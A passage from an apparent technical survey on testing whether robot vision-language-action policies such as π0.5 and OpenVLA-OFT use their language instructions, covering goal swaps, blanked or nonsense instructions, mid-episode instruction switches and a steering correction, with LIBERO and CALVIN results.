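The term in brackets is the instruction's contribution to the action. Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy, and larger values exaggerate that contribution. The experiments used ω = 1.5 for π0.5 and ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. One variant gets a(v) by running the same model without the instruction, and the other uses a second model trained only on images.

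| Model | Guidance | Touches commanded object | Completes commanded task | Completes default task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | same model | 5.8% | 0.9% | 76.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | second model | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |
| π0.5 | none | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | same model | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5 | second model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

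If the instruction had no effect on the action, the bracket would be zero and no value of ω would change the action. The gains for π0.5 therefore show that the policy contains a goal signal that points toward the commanded object at least some of the time but is often too weak to determine the outcome. In the gripper example, ω = 1.5 moves the resting point from 25 to 37.5 mm from the default object, still far short of the other object. A scale of 8 would move it there but would also multiply any error in the instruction's contribution by eight. Fang and colleagues found that too high a scale made the robot's movements less accurate.

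The gains were modest. With the same-model variant, π0.5 completed the default task 17 percentage points less often but the commanded task only 4 points more often. Most of the drop was offset by an increase in trials where the robot completed neither task.

The second-model variant produces better numbers but is weaker evidence about the goal signal. Its bracketed term compares two separately trained networks, so it includes every difference between them, not just the instruction. Moving away from a model that has learned only the default behavior also discourages that behavior regardless of the instruction. This may be what happened with OpenVLA-OFT, where the default rate nearly halved but the commanded rate rose by less than two points.

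Amplification also strengthens every effect of the instruction, including unhelpful ones. Zhang and colleagues applied the same-model variant to π0.5, and success on ordinary LIBERO fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. When they moved a can of soup and asked for it, guidance reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50. The arm mostly went to where the soup had been in training, because the model had partly learned to associate the word "soup" with that location.

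### Which changes of instruction work

Fei and colleagues ran an earlier version of the swap as part of *LIBERO-Plus*. They replaced the target object in both the instruction and the success check with another object from the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the recordings they looked at, the robot carried out the original task. For example, a robot told to put butter in the basket put the soup there.

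They conclude that the models rely on fixed links between observations and actions. This fits their examples, but those come from the Object suite, where each scene has its own task, so training gives models the least reason to read the instruction. Their rewording tests suggest that other suites differ. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on Object but only 53.2% on Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. Rewording wouldn't reduce the Goal score so much if the model ignored the instruction.

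*LangGap* groups goal swaps by which part of the instruction changes. Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO layouts and ran π0.5 on each one 20 times. The model completed 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What changes | Example | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | take the ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination | put it on the stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0% |
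| Spatial description | the bowl beside the plate, not the one beside the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | open a drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

Success rates differ as much between tasks within a row as they do between rows, except for destinations, where every task scored zero. The robot opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 trials and the bottom one in none. Nine of the eleven successes with spatial descriptions came from a single task. The last two rows include so few tasks that their percentages depend heavily on which ones Hou and Zhao included.

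The zero for destinations is the most striking result, but π0.5 can follow a destination where training gave it several to choose from in the same scene. It completed 97% of trials on the original tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite, which include putting the bowl on the plate, on the stove and on top of the cabinet. Twelve of the thirteen new destination tasks are in the Spatial suite, where training offered no such choice. Hou and Zhao therefore go too far in concluding that the model almost completely ignores descriptions of where to put things. *LangGap* also records only success, so its figures don't show whether the robot went to the old destination or dropped the object on the way to the new one.

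The overall 21.4% is low, but it is high enough to rule out a goal-blind policy in some scenes. The Object suite has 10 original tasks, each in its own scene, and 22 new ones. A policy that can't see the instruction can complete at most one task per scene, so it can complete at most 10 of the 32 tasks, or 31%. π0.5 completed 100% of the original trials and 37.7% of the new ones, which averages 57% across the 32 tasks, so the instruction must be affecting what it does.

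That 37.7% is hard to reconcile with the 5.8% that Fang and colleagues report for the same model in their Object suite. The choice of replacement objects may explain part of the gap, since success on *LangGap*'s object changes ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task. The two teams may also have used different trained versions. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, completed 48.3% of the original tasks in Hou and Zhao's tests but 94.2% in Fang and colleagues' tests. Comparing a named model's scores across these benchmarks therefore requires checking that both teams used the same weights.

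Training data appears to matter more than architecture. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues varied how many demonstrations of an alternative task they added to the 20 of the default. With none, π0.5 never put the cup in the basket when told to. With one it succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, and with two it succeeded in 8. A task involving the left-hand cup of three identical ones was harder, with 0, 1 and 4 successes in 10 trials for the same numbers of demonstrations. Hou and Zhao got weaker results with more tasks. Training on five new tasks raised success on them from 0% to 28%, but only to 4% when they mixed in the 40 original tasks.

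A version of π0.5 trained on more varied scenes follows a swapped instruction almost as often as the original one. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the model on simulated scenes where several objects are equally easy to pick up and only the instruction identifies the right one. It then tested the model in 100 fixed scenes of six objects, first with the original instruction and then with one naming another visible object. The model reached the named object in 74% of the original runs and 72% of the swapped ones. A policy that picked one of the six objects at random would be right about one time in six.

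### Goals on a scale

When the goal is a number, the experimenter can use a graph instead of a table to compare commanded and achieved goals. The experimenter runs the agent several times at each of a range of targets and plots the average result against the target. An agent that hits every target produces a diagonal line, and one that ignores its target produces a flat line. A downward slope indicates an inverter.

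In 2021, Chen, Lu and colleagues plotted achieved scores against target scores for Decision Transformer, the policy whose goal input is the total reward it should collect. The graph shows whether asking for a low score produces one, which their comparison with a network given no target had left open. Achieved scores rose with the target in all the tasks they plotted, and matched it almost exactly in the Atari game Pong and two simulated walking tasks.

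The graph can also look bad for an agent that reads its target perfectly. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain that this happens when the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose that in the two-door room the red door always pays 1, while the blue door pays 3 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The training data contain equal numbers of trips through each door. An agent that imitates the trips that earned R chooses door a with probability

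π(a|R) = p(R|a) · p(a) / p(R).

Every trip that earned 3 went through the blue door, so the agent always chooses blue when commanded to earn 3. But the payoff from blue depends on luck, and the agent earns 0.75 on average. The same happens when the command is 0, because only blue trips earned 0.

| Commanded return | Door chosen | Average return achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | blue | 0.75 |
| 1 | red | 1 |
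| 3 | blue | 0.75 |

The agent gets less when asked for 3 than when asked for 1. The goal input completely controls the action, but the action need not produce the requested outcome, because lucky outcomes in the training data were attributed to the agent's actions. Relabeling with states that an agent reached by accident can cause the same mistake.

To fix this, Paster and colleagues group the training trajectories so that luck doesn't determine the group, then use each group's average return as the goal. In this example, all blue trips would be labeled 0.75 and all red trips 1, and the agent would achieve each on average. They report that results matched targets better than with ordinary return conditioning in every environment they tested, including the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random.

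With any one seed, the blue door either always yields 3 or always yields 0, so a single pair of runs might suggest that the command works perfectly or that it has the opposite effect. The experimenter should use the same seed within each pair and average over many pairs with different seeds.

### What a passed swap leaves open

If the outcomes differ between commands by more than chance, the goal input caused the difference, and the table shows its direction. This conclusion holds for the goals and starting situations the experimenter tried. The test doesn't establish how the goal produces the outcome.

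In the two-door room, the red door is always on the left, so a policy could have learned that "red" means "go left" without using any information about the doors. It would pass every swap described above, and only exchanging the doors would show that it ignores them.

Zhang and colleagues found VLAs that behave much like this. They kept five LIBERO scenes unchanged, asked for a different object in each, and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the location for the scene's original task. π0, a variant of it and usually π0.5 responded to the new request, but they went to where the requested object had been in its own training scene, even though it was now visible somewhere else. For these models, the instruction selects a remembered location. If the object had been in its usual place, the test would have counted this behavior as following the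 instruction.

The first-step reader and the lookup policy also produce the same four-run table as the reader, so this test can't distinguish the three. Simple swaps are an easy test of language. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which used them alongside empty and negated instructions, calls its prompts very basic and recommends harder ones, such as an instruction to place a red cup behind a blue bowl.

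Every command in a swap is feasible, so the test shows whether the goal determines which task the agent does, but not whether it determines if the agent acts at all. The π0.5 policy that passed the swap in *InstructMove* still reached for some object in 99% of runs when the instruction named one that wasn't there.

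## Removing, masking or scrambling the goal input

A goal swap requires a second feasible task in every scene and a way to detect when the agent completes it. Goal ablation requires neither. The experimenter deletes the goal input, or overwrites it with something that doesn't specify a goal, and measures how much success on the original task drops. Writing ∅ for the replacement, the test estimates

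P(outcome g | s, do(G=g)) − P(outcome g | s, do(G=∅)).

This is the outcome effect used for swaps, with ∅ in place of the second goal. The result is harder to interpret because networks are trained to respond to goals but usually not to ∅. Success can drop because the agent has lost information it was using to choose its task, or because an unfamiliar input disrupts behavior that never depended on the goal.

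### Why the size of the drop can mislead

These causes can be badly confused in the two-door room. The table compares four policies in ordinary episodes, where the lamp matches the commanded door 95% of the time. The last column gives the effect of a goal swap on the outcome.

| Policy | Success with the goal | Success with a blank | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader that follows the lamp if the goal is blank | 100% | 95% | 1 |
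| Lamp-follower | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Lamp-follower that stands still if the goal is blank | 95% | 0% | 0 |
| Inverter that follows the lamp if the goal is blank | 0% | 95% | −1 |

The largest drop comes from a policy that won't move unless the goal input contains something, but whose choice of door never depends on the goal. The reader, which the goal controls completely, loses five points, and would lose none if the lamp were always right. An unchanged score may therefore mean that the goal was redundant in these episodes, not that the agent can't use it. Blanking the goal also changes the inverter's behavior and raises its score, so a changed score doesn't show that the agent was using the goal correctly.

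Randomizing the lamp doesn't fully solve this. The reader would drop from 100% to 50% and the lamp-follower that stands still would drop from 50% to 0%, so both would lose 50 points. Their scores with the goal do distinguish them, because only the reader beats the 50% ceiling for goal-blind policies.

### Choosing a replacement

Each possible replacement has its own complications.

| Replacement | Has the network met it? | Complication |
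|---|---|---|
| Empty string | only if some training examples had no instruction | the agent may stall or move erratically |
| Zero vector | depends on how goals are encoded | zeros can be a real goal, such as the origin of a map or a target return of 0 |
| Average of the training goals | rarely | the average of two positions can be a bare patch of table |
| Random training goal | yes, but perhaps never in this scene | the agent may carry it out, which makes the test a goal swap |
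| Nonsense text | no | it may keep clues to the original, such as its length |
| Neutral command, such as "remain still" | only if the training data included it | an agent that obeys will stop, so its success falls to zero |

Results from a neutral command are the easiest to misinterpret, because it is still a command. If the robot stops when told to remain still, it gets the same score on the original task as if the instruction had confused it. If it carries on with the default task, it has ignored the command, or perhaps never learned what it means. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports a related failure. When told "do not" followed by the task, π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 with the normal instruction. A policy that treats each sentence as a label for a task would do this, since the negated sentence still contains the label.

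Scrambled text has a different weakness, which is that it keeps the instruction's keywords. Shuffling "put the bowl on the stove" leaves "bowl" and "stove" in place, so a policy that responds to keywords can perform just as well. Even text without any meaningful words can distinguish tasks. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* replaced each instruction with function words that took up the same number of tokens, the units into which a language model splits text, which kept the rest of the prompt in its usual position. On LIBERO's Goal suite, success fell from 139 to 12 of 150 episodes for π0.5 and from 91 to 3 of 100 for GR00T N1.5, an open model from Nvidia. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 30 to 6 of 30, but all six successes came from two tasks, which it completed every time. With the same scene and the same uninformative text for all ten tasks, it should have been able to complete only one. The length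 of the filler or small differences in the starting positions may have revealed the task.

Replacing the goal with a random training goal comes closest to removing the goal's information without adding an unfamiliar input. If the experimenter draws the replacement from p(g|s), the distribution of goals paired with scene s in training, the agent acts as if it had guessed its goal from the scene. In the two-door room, every input would be familiar, and the reader's success would drop from 100% to 90.5%, the same score as an imitator that samples its goals.

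Sampling a replacement goal from p(g|s) fails where researchers would most like to use it. In LIBERO's Object suite, the training data pair each scene with only one instruction, so sampling always returns the original. Any other input, including a blank one, is new to the network in that scene.

### How robots perform without an instruction

Two papers tested trained VLAs on LIBERO without instructions. The table gives the success rates in percent. For comparison, the last row shows the policy that Lian and colleagues trained on images alone. With normal instructions, each of the other models scored at least 83% on every suite listed for it.

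| Model | Tested by | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fang and colleagues | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | 58.0 | 96.0 | 12.0 | – |
| π0.5 | Fang and colleagues | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0.5 | *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | 55.0 | 31.6 | 5.8 | 56.6 |
| π0 | Fang and colleagues | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
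| X-VLA | *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | 48.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 28.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | – | 70.0 | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| SmolVLA | *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | – | 0.0 | – | – |
| Trained on images alone | Lian and colleagues | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |

The collapse on Goal adds almost no information, since the shared scene limits any policy without the instruction to about 10%. The scores well below that are more informative. A robot that did the same one of the ten tasks every time would score 10%, so π0 at 3.4% and GR00T at 0% were failing to complete even a default task reliably. For these two models, blanking the instruction seems to have done more than hide which task to do.

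On the Object suite, a policy trained on images alone scores 99.6%, while the models' scores range from 0% to 98.2%. In Fang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT scores within two points of the image-only policy on every suite except Spatial, where it scores seven points lower. It also carried out the default Object task when told to move something else, so there is little reason to think the instruction guides it in those scenes.

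Fang and colleagues write that all the models they tested retain high performance without language. This claim fits OpenVLA-OFT, which averaged 69.1% across the suites, much better than it fits π0, which averaged 18.5%. π0's low score alone does not show that it depends heavily on its instructions. We can check whether it does using their goal swaps, which used the same Object layouts. The table shows how often each model completed the default task under three conditions.

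| Model | Told to do the default task | Told to move another object | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 66.8% | 56.6% |
| π0 | 98.8% | 45.0% | 26.8% |

A command to move another object should pull the arm away from the default task, whereas a blank should only remove the guidance toward it. If blanking did only that, the last column should be at least as high as the middle one. For π0.5 and π0 it is lower, so part of their drop probably comes from the blank itself. Another possible explanation is that the competing command also involves picking something up and moving it, and the arm may depend on that part of the sentence. Either way, we can't use π0's 72-point drop to measure how much the model relies on the instruction to choose the object.

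GR00T shows the opposite pattern, doing worse with a wrong instruction than with an empty one. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, it completed 70% of Object episodes with an empty string and 50% when the instruction named the wrong object. On Long, the rates were 67% and 47%. We would expect this if the empty string removed guidance without causing much disruption and the wrong name drew the arm away from the correct object.

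Recording what the robot does helps separate the two causes. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 trials of pick-and-place tasks. With no instruction, the grasps still centered mainly on the object from the scene's training task. The arm was therefore still acting, mostly on that default object, even in trials that a success rate might count as failures. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* also found that the model keeps the skill when the instruction is empty. Copying internal activations from normal runs into runs with an empty string raised π0.5's success on Object from 22% to 70%.

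The results for SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, are harder to explain. It succeeded in 89.2% of Object episodes with instructions but failed all 500 with an empty string. In a smaller check, it succeeded in 11 of 12 episodes with the true instruction but failed all 12 with each of three replacements (an empty prompt, a single token and an irrelevant text). A complete breakdown seems likely, but the 500 failures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each of the ten tasks always began from the same starting state. If each scene had six objects and the arm habitually went for an arbitrary one, it would have about a 16% chance of missing the right object in all ten scenes, and repeating each scene 50 times wouldn't change that.

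Training data seem to matter here as much as network design. The same paper tested a version of SmolVLA trained on MetaWorld, a simulated set of 50 tabletop tasks. Replacing the instructions with an empty string lowered its success rate from 85% to 82% on easy tasks and from 62% to 41% on hard ones. The paper argues that language becomes necessary only when the scene leaves the task unclear. That fits most of its results, but not SmolVLA on Object, where the scene identifies the task and the robot still fails without the instruction.

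An unfamiliar input doesn't always make an agent fail. Fei and colleagues blacked out robots' cameras instead of their instructions. Success fell to nearly zero when every view was black, as expected for a robot that can't see. But when they blacked out only the outside camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a blank disrupts behavior for each network and input.

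### Why two papers disagree about the same model

Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 kept 56.6% success on Object without instructions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports 22.0% in a first batch of 50 episodes and 31.6% in a run of 500. The 95% Wilson interval for the first batch is 13% to 35%, so the paper's two results are consistent with each other but not with Fang and colleagues' result. The papers are close on Goal, at 10.2% in one and 5.8% to 6.0% in the other, but the shared scene keeps scores low on Goal whatever the robot does.

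Part of the gap may come from the starting states. In the larger run, the evaluation software started every episode of a task from the same state. If outcomes within a task have a correlation of 0.5, the interval around 31.6% is about ±21 points instead of ±4. But the choice of starting states would be as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and π0.5 scored lower than in Fang and colleagues' tests on all four suites, which suggests a common cause.

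The model may have been slightly weaker overall in this setup. With instructions, it scored 91.0% on Object, compared with 98.2% for Fang and colleagues. That 7-point difference is too small to explain a 25-point gap alone, though a weaker policy might also lose more when the instruction is blank. The paper stopped every episode after 300 steps, which could count slow attempts as failures, but a time limit should lower scores most on Long, and the gap there is only 15 points.

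The network may also receive different inputs in the two papers' blank-instruction tests. Fang and colleagues describe dropping the language input, while the other paper passes an empty string, which can leave the fixed words that surround an instruction in the prompt. Running both versions on the same weights and starting states would show whether this difference affects behavior.

The two papers disagree about OpenVLA-OFT as well as π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT kept 83.2% on Spatial in one paper and 58.0% in the other, although the results for Object and Goal nearly match. A no-instruction score therefore depends on the model, the blank instruction used and the evaluation setup. Two models' scores are comparable only if the same team tested both in the same way, and even then one model may simply handle blank instructions better.

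### Nonsense text and a puzzling blank

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced instructions with nonsense tokens and found that the robot's trajectories stayed nearly identical. They take this as evidence that high LIBERO scores come from memorized movements rather than from understanding the task. Unlike the blanks above, the nonsense text evidently didn't disrupt the arm in the cases they show, so the result is evidence that those movements didn't depend on the instruction.

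They support this with example trajectories rather than a success rate, and the conclusion can't hold for every suite. Zhou and colleagues list OpenVLA at 98% on LIBERO's Goal suite with normal instructions, a score it could not reach without using the text. If the nonsense instruction carries no trace of the original, it can leave at most about one of the suite's ten behaviors unchanged. The finding can apply only where the scene already identifies the task, which makes the instruction redundant.

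Fei and colleagues ran an earlier blank-instruction test on all four suites. OpenVLA-OFT's score on Object hardly changed, which agrees with both later papers. But they report a significant drop only on Long, which they attribute to long tasks depending more on instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the structure of the benchmark. If the blank instruction reached the network, Goal should have fallen to around 10%, as it did in both later papers. Fang and colleagues found that Long stayed at 85.0%. Mislabeled suites would explain the reversal, but that is a guess, and the blank instruction may have failed to reach the model on Goal for some other reason.

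### Training a policy without the goal

Training a new policy with the goal withheld from the start avoids the unfamiliar-input problem, because the policy has only ever received a blank goal input. The method became well known through vision-and-language navigation, where an agent follows written directions through a building. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2019) trained agents with one type of input removed. Some scored far above previously published baselines, and the researchers argued that such agents reveal dataset biases better than random guessing does.

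The drawback is that this tests the task, not the agent. SmolVLA scores 0% on Object with a blank goal input, although anyone judging only by the 99.6% that Lian and colleagues' policy scored there would have expected the blank to make no difference.

The two kinds of ablation are most useful together. If an agent with a blanked goal matches the trained baseline, as OpenVLA-OFT nearly does, the blank hasn't noticeably disrupted it, and it can use almost everything the scene offers. If the agent scores well below the baseline, it may rely on the goal, or the blank may have disrupted it. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, so the next step is to give the agent a different familiar goal.

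A compromise is to remove the instruction from a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to work both with and without it. Researchers often train image generators this way. Fang and colleagues tried it with π0.5, then ran the resulting network both with and without the instruction in their guidance method, which amplifies the instruction's effect. On LIBERO-CF's Spatial suite, this network completed the commanded task in 3.7% of trials and the default task in 86.5%. The ordinary π0.5 without guidance completed them in 24.4% and 56.9% of trials, respectively.

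Fang and colleagues conclude that dropping instructions in training weakened the model's response to language. This is unsurprising in LIBERO, because each example without an instruction trains the network to infer the task from the image, which is possible in most of the suites. Training this way would make a blank instruction familiar to the network before the test, but it would also make the network being tested less responsive to its goal.

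## Changing the goal partway through an episode

Swaps and ablations change the goal input only before the agent moves, so they can't test the third of the four claims, that the agent continues to use its goal as it acts. Testing that claim requires changing the goal partway through the episode.

Suppose the lamp in the two-door room is red, and the goal starts as red but changes to blue at step five. The table adds a policy, the *rememberer*, which stores the first goal it receives and uses that goal for the rest of the run. The last column describes a fresh run that begins at step five, from the position the policy had reached, with blue as its only goal.

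| Policy | Side before the switch | Door after the switch | Door in the fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | left | blue | blue |
| First-step reader | left | red | red |
| Rememberer | left | red | blue |
| Lamp-follower | left | red | red |
| Inverter | right | red | red |

Only the reader reaches the blue door. The other four agents all go through the red door, but for different reasons, so ending at the old goal doesn't prove that an agent was still pursuing it. The inverter responds to the switch immediately by crossing to the wrong side. The lamp-follower never used either goal, which swapping the goal at the start would already have shown.

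The first-step reader and the rememberer behave identically until the fresh run. In that run, the rememberer goes to the blue door because it has no old goal in memory, while the first-step reader still goes to the red door because it is standing on the left. The fresh run therefore distinguishes the effect of remembering the old goal from the effect of the current position.

### How to run a switch

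1. **Start the agent on the old goal and let it act for t steps.** The experimenter can fix t in advance or wait for an event, such as the gripper touching an object.
2. **Replace the goal input and discard any queued actions.** Many robot policies predict a batch of actions at a time. π0, for example, predicts 50. If it carried out all 50 before its next prediction, a switch at step 10 would have no effect until step 50, however well the network followed instructions.
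3. **Clear any cached context, or deliberately keep it.** Some policies store earlier images and actions, which can carry traces of the old goal.
4. **Score three things:** whether the agent completes the new goal, whether it completes the old one or some other task, and how many steps pass before it changes course.

The delay matters because a robot with enough time could finish the old task before starting the new one and still pass. In the two-door room, the delay is the number of steps before the agent crosses over. For a robot arm, it could be the number of steps before the gripper starts moving steadily toward the new target.

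Many vision-language-action models receive only the current images, the arm's position and the instruction. Once the queued actions are cleared, changing the instruction mid-episode gives such a model the same inputs as a fresh run from the same state, so any continued pursuit of the old goal must come from the scene and the arm's position. If a policy keeps a history, the experimenter should test the switch with and without clearing it. This comparison is especially relevant to language-model agents, because their old instructions usually stay in context and their goals can drift even without a switch.

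A second control checks that a competent agent could still finish after the switch. In the two-door room, crossing takes one step, so the reader can obey a switch as late as step ten. If crossing took three steps, even the reader would fail after a switch at step nine. The simplest safeguard is to restart the step count at the switch. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* includes a "temporal switch", which changes the prompt partway through an episode, among its six prompt conditions, but caps its episodes at 300 steps. Under that cap, a switch at step 200 leaves 100 steps for the new task, so later switches would look harder even for an agent that responded instantly. The paper's main comparison of prompts covers correct, empty and wrong-object instructions, not the switch.

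Extra time doesn't help if the old task has left the robot in a position it can't recover from, such as holding an object that it must put down first. The experimenter can check for this by having a person or a scripted controller try to finish the new task from a sample of the states in which the goal was switched.

### Five robot policies on LIBERO

*DERAIL* (2026) applied this test to three VLAs and two world-action models, which are robot policies that also learn to predict how a scene will change. It used LIBERO's Goal suite, where only the instruction distinguishes the ten tasks. Each policy attempted all 90 possible switches between tasks at each switching time. After each switch, the experimenters discarded queued actions, cleared cached context and allowed 300 more actions. The table gives success on the new task.

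| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

Every policy does worse the later the switch comes. The decline is fast. The simulation runs at about 20 steps per second, so step 25 comes little more than a second into the movement. π0.5's success rate falls from 90.0% to 34.4% when the switch comes 15 steps later, and to 17.8% when it comes at step 60. Lack of time is unlikely to explain this, because in a larger set of runs with a switch at step 25, π0.5's successes took an average of 130 steps after the switch, less than half the number allowed.

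After a switch, the new goal is equally likely to be any of the nine other tasks. A policy that ignored the new instruction and always did one particular task from each switching state would therefore succeed at most one time in nine, or 11.1% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT's 12.2% at steps 20 and 25 is one run above that ceiling, and π0's 13.3% is two runs above it, so these scores give almost no evidence that the new instruction had any effect. π0.5 and LingBot-VA score far above the ceiling at step 25, so their behavior still depends on the new goal, though less reliably the further the old task has progressed.

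The 90 runs are also not fully independent. All of them begin from the same state, and the nine runs that share an old task reach the switch in nearly the same position, so there are about ten distinct switching states for each policy and switch time. The decline across five policies is convincing, but small differences in the table are unreliable. *DERAIL* also acknowledges that comparisons between policies are uneven, because a faster policy has made more progress on the old task by step 25 and so faces a harder switch.

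### Fresh runs from a half-finished task

The second benchmark in *DERAIL* is built on CALVIN, another robot simulator, and has four tasks: lifting a red, a pink or a blue block, and pressing a button. The experimenters trained each policy on 50 ordinary demonstrations per task, none of which changed task partway. A script then moved the arm partway along the path for one task and saved the state. The policy started a new run from that state with the instruction for a different task, and never received the old instruction. There are 240 runs for each range of progress along the path, and each run allows 180 actions.

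In these runs, π0.5 succeeded 23.3% of the time from early saved states, 5.8% from middle ones and 0.8% from late ones. No policy exceeded 25.0% from early states or 0.8% from late ones. The robot had no earlier instruction in memory, so memory can't explain the failures.

*DERAIL* also ran live switches with the same four tasks. It reports how often the robot completed a wrong task, both as a share of all runs and as a share of failures. Dividing the first share by the second gives the failure rate. For switches between steps 3 and 9, π0.5 completed a wrong task in 3.3% of all runs and 9.5% of failures, so about 35% of runs failed and 65% succeeded. The same calculation for later switches allows a comparison with the fresh runs. Each cell gives the approximate success rate for live switches, then the reported rate for fresh runs.

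| Progress on the old task | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 9–15 | 8% / 11.3% | 12% / 22.1% | 15% / 23.3% |
| Steps 15–21 | 10% / 5.4% | 2% / 6.7% | 6% / 5.8% |
| Steps 21–27 | 8% / 0.0% | 0% / 0.0% | 0% / 0.8% |

The policies do somewhat better in fresh runs in the earliest range, but about the same or worse after that. If they were failing because they remembered the old goal, they should do much better in fresh runs. The two kinds of run match only approximately, because the script may leave the arm in positions that the policy wouldn't have reached by itself. Still, the results from both suggest that the arm's current position is the main problem.

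The robot may fail because its position pulls it toward the old task, or because it attempts the new task from an unfamiliar starting position and fumbles. *DERAIL* calls the failure "trajectory hijacking" and counts both completing another task and drifting partway toward one. In the live CALVIN runs, completed wrong tasks made up 17.5% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, 17.0% of π0's and 14.6% of π0.5's, but only 3.1% of LingBot-VA's and 1.3% of Fast-WAM's. Most failures were therefore in the "other" category, where drift and fumbling are hard to separate. The evidence for a pull is strongest for π0, whose wrong-task completions rose from none of its failures in the earliest range to 31.4% in the latest.

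Comparing actions in a fixed state supports the same explanation. For each state, the experimenters gave π0.5 the same image with four instructions. The predicted movements differed clearly in some states but were nearly identical when the gripper was close to an object. OpenVLA-OFT's attention can also stay on the old object after the goal changes.

### Telling a moving robot to remain still

A command to stop mostly rules out lack of skill as the reason a robot fails to comply, because standing still requires no reaching or grasping. But the robot must be able to interpret the command. Before any special training, OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 96.2% of runs on LIBERO's Object suite even though it was told from the start to "remain still".

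*DERAIL* therefore fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 100 examples in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm didn't move, along with 50 ordinary demonstrations. The examples started from positions across the workspace and lasted 20 steps each. The experimenters then started the robot on each of the ten Goal tasks and switched the instruction to "remain still" at step 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25, for 50 runs in all.

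The gripper traveled 7.9 cm on average in the first 20 steps after the switch and 41.3 cm in 100 steps. After 100 steps it was 23.2 cm from its position at the switch, and at least 10.0 cm away in every run, so the robot never held its position or just trembled in place.

The test shows that this training didn't produce a reliable stop command, but not how much of the failure comes from the robot having already begun a task. Giving the same command at the start of an episode would show whether the robot had learned it at all during fine-tuning. Comparing against runs where the robot continues under its old instruction would show whether "remain still" at least slowed it down.

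A related experiment examined what keeps the arm moving. The experimenters began with the arm partway toward a bowl and told OpenVLA-OFT to remain still, then changed what its cameras showed. They ran each condition from 20 starting arrangements.

| What the policy received | Bowl lifted |
|---|---|
| Normal images and the original instruction | 20 of 20 |
| Normal images and "remain still" | 20 of 20 |
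| Only the robot and the bowl visible | 17 of 20 |
| Images frozen at the start of the episode | 0 of 20 |
| Robot hidden from the outside camera, wrist image frozen | 0 of 20 |

The command did not affect whether the robot lifted the bowl. Most runs did not require the other objects or the plate where the bowl was meant to go. This looks like the behavior of the first-step reader. The two conditions with no lifts are weaker evidence, because a frozen image conflicts with the arm's real position and could disrupt the policy, as an unfamiliar blank instruction can. The experiment also used only one task.

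### Steering away from competing tasks

The remedy in *DERAIL*, called Counterfactual Action Steering, needs no further training. At each prediction, it compares the gripper's position with recorded demonstrations and picks out the tasks, other than the new one, whose paths pass nearby. It then runs the same policy on the same image with each of those tasks' instructions. If a_new is the action predicted under the new instruction and aⱼ the action under competing instruction j, the robot executes

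a_new + Σⱼ wⱼ · (a_new − aⱼ).

The weight wⱼ grows as the gripper gets closer to the demonstrated path for task j, and the simulation experiments capped it at 0.6. The correction does not change the command to open or close the gripper.

Suppose a robot is reaching for a red block when the instruction changes to a blue block in the opposite direction. The policy would move the gripper 10 mm toward red under the old instruction and 3 mm toward red under the new one, a difference of 7 mm toward blue. At the maximum weight, the correction is 60% of this difference, or 4.2 mm, so the gripper moves 1.2 mm toward blue. If the new instruction had reduced the movement only to 6 mm, the correction would be 2.4 mm and the gripper would still move 3.6 mm toward red. If the two predictions were identical, there would be no correction.

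| π0.5 | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, switch at step 10 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| LIBERO, switch at step 25 | 34.4% | 44.4% |
| CALVIN, early saved states | 23.3% | 77.1% |
| CALVIN, middle saved states | 5.8% | 54.6% |
| CALVIN, late saved states | 0.8% | 14.2% |

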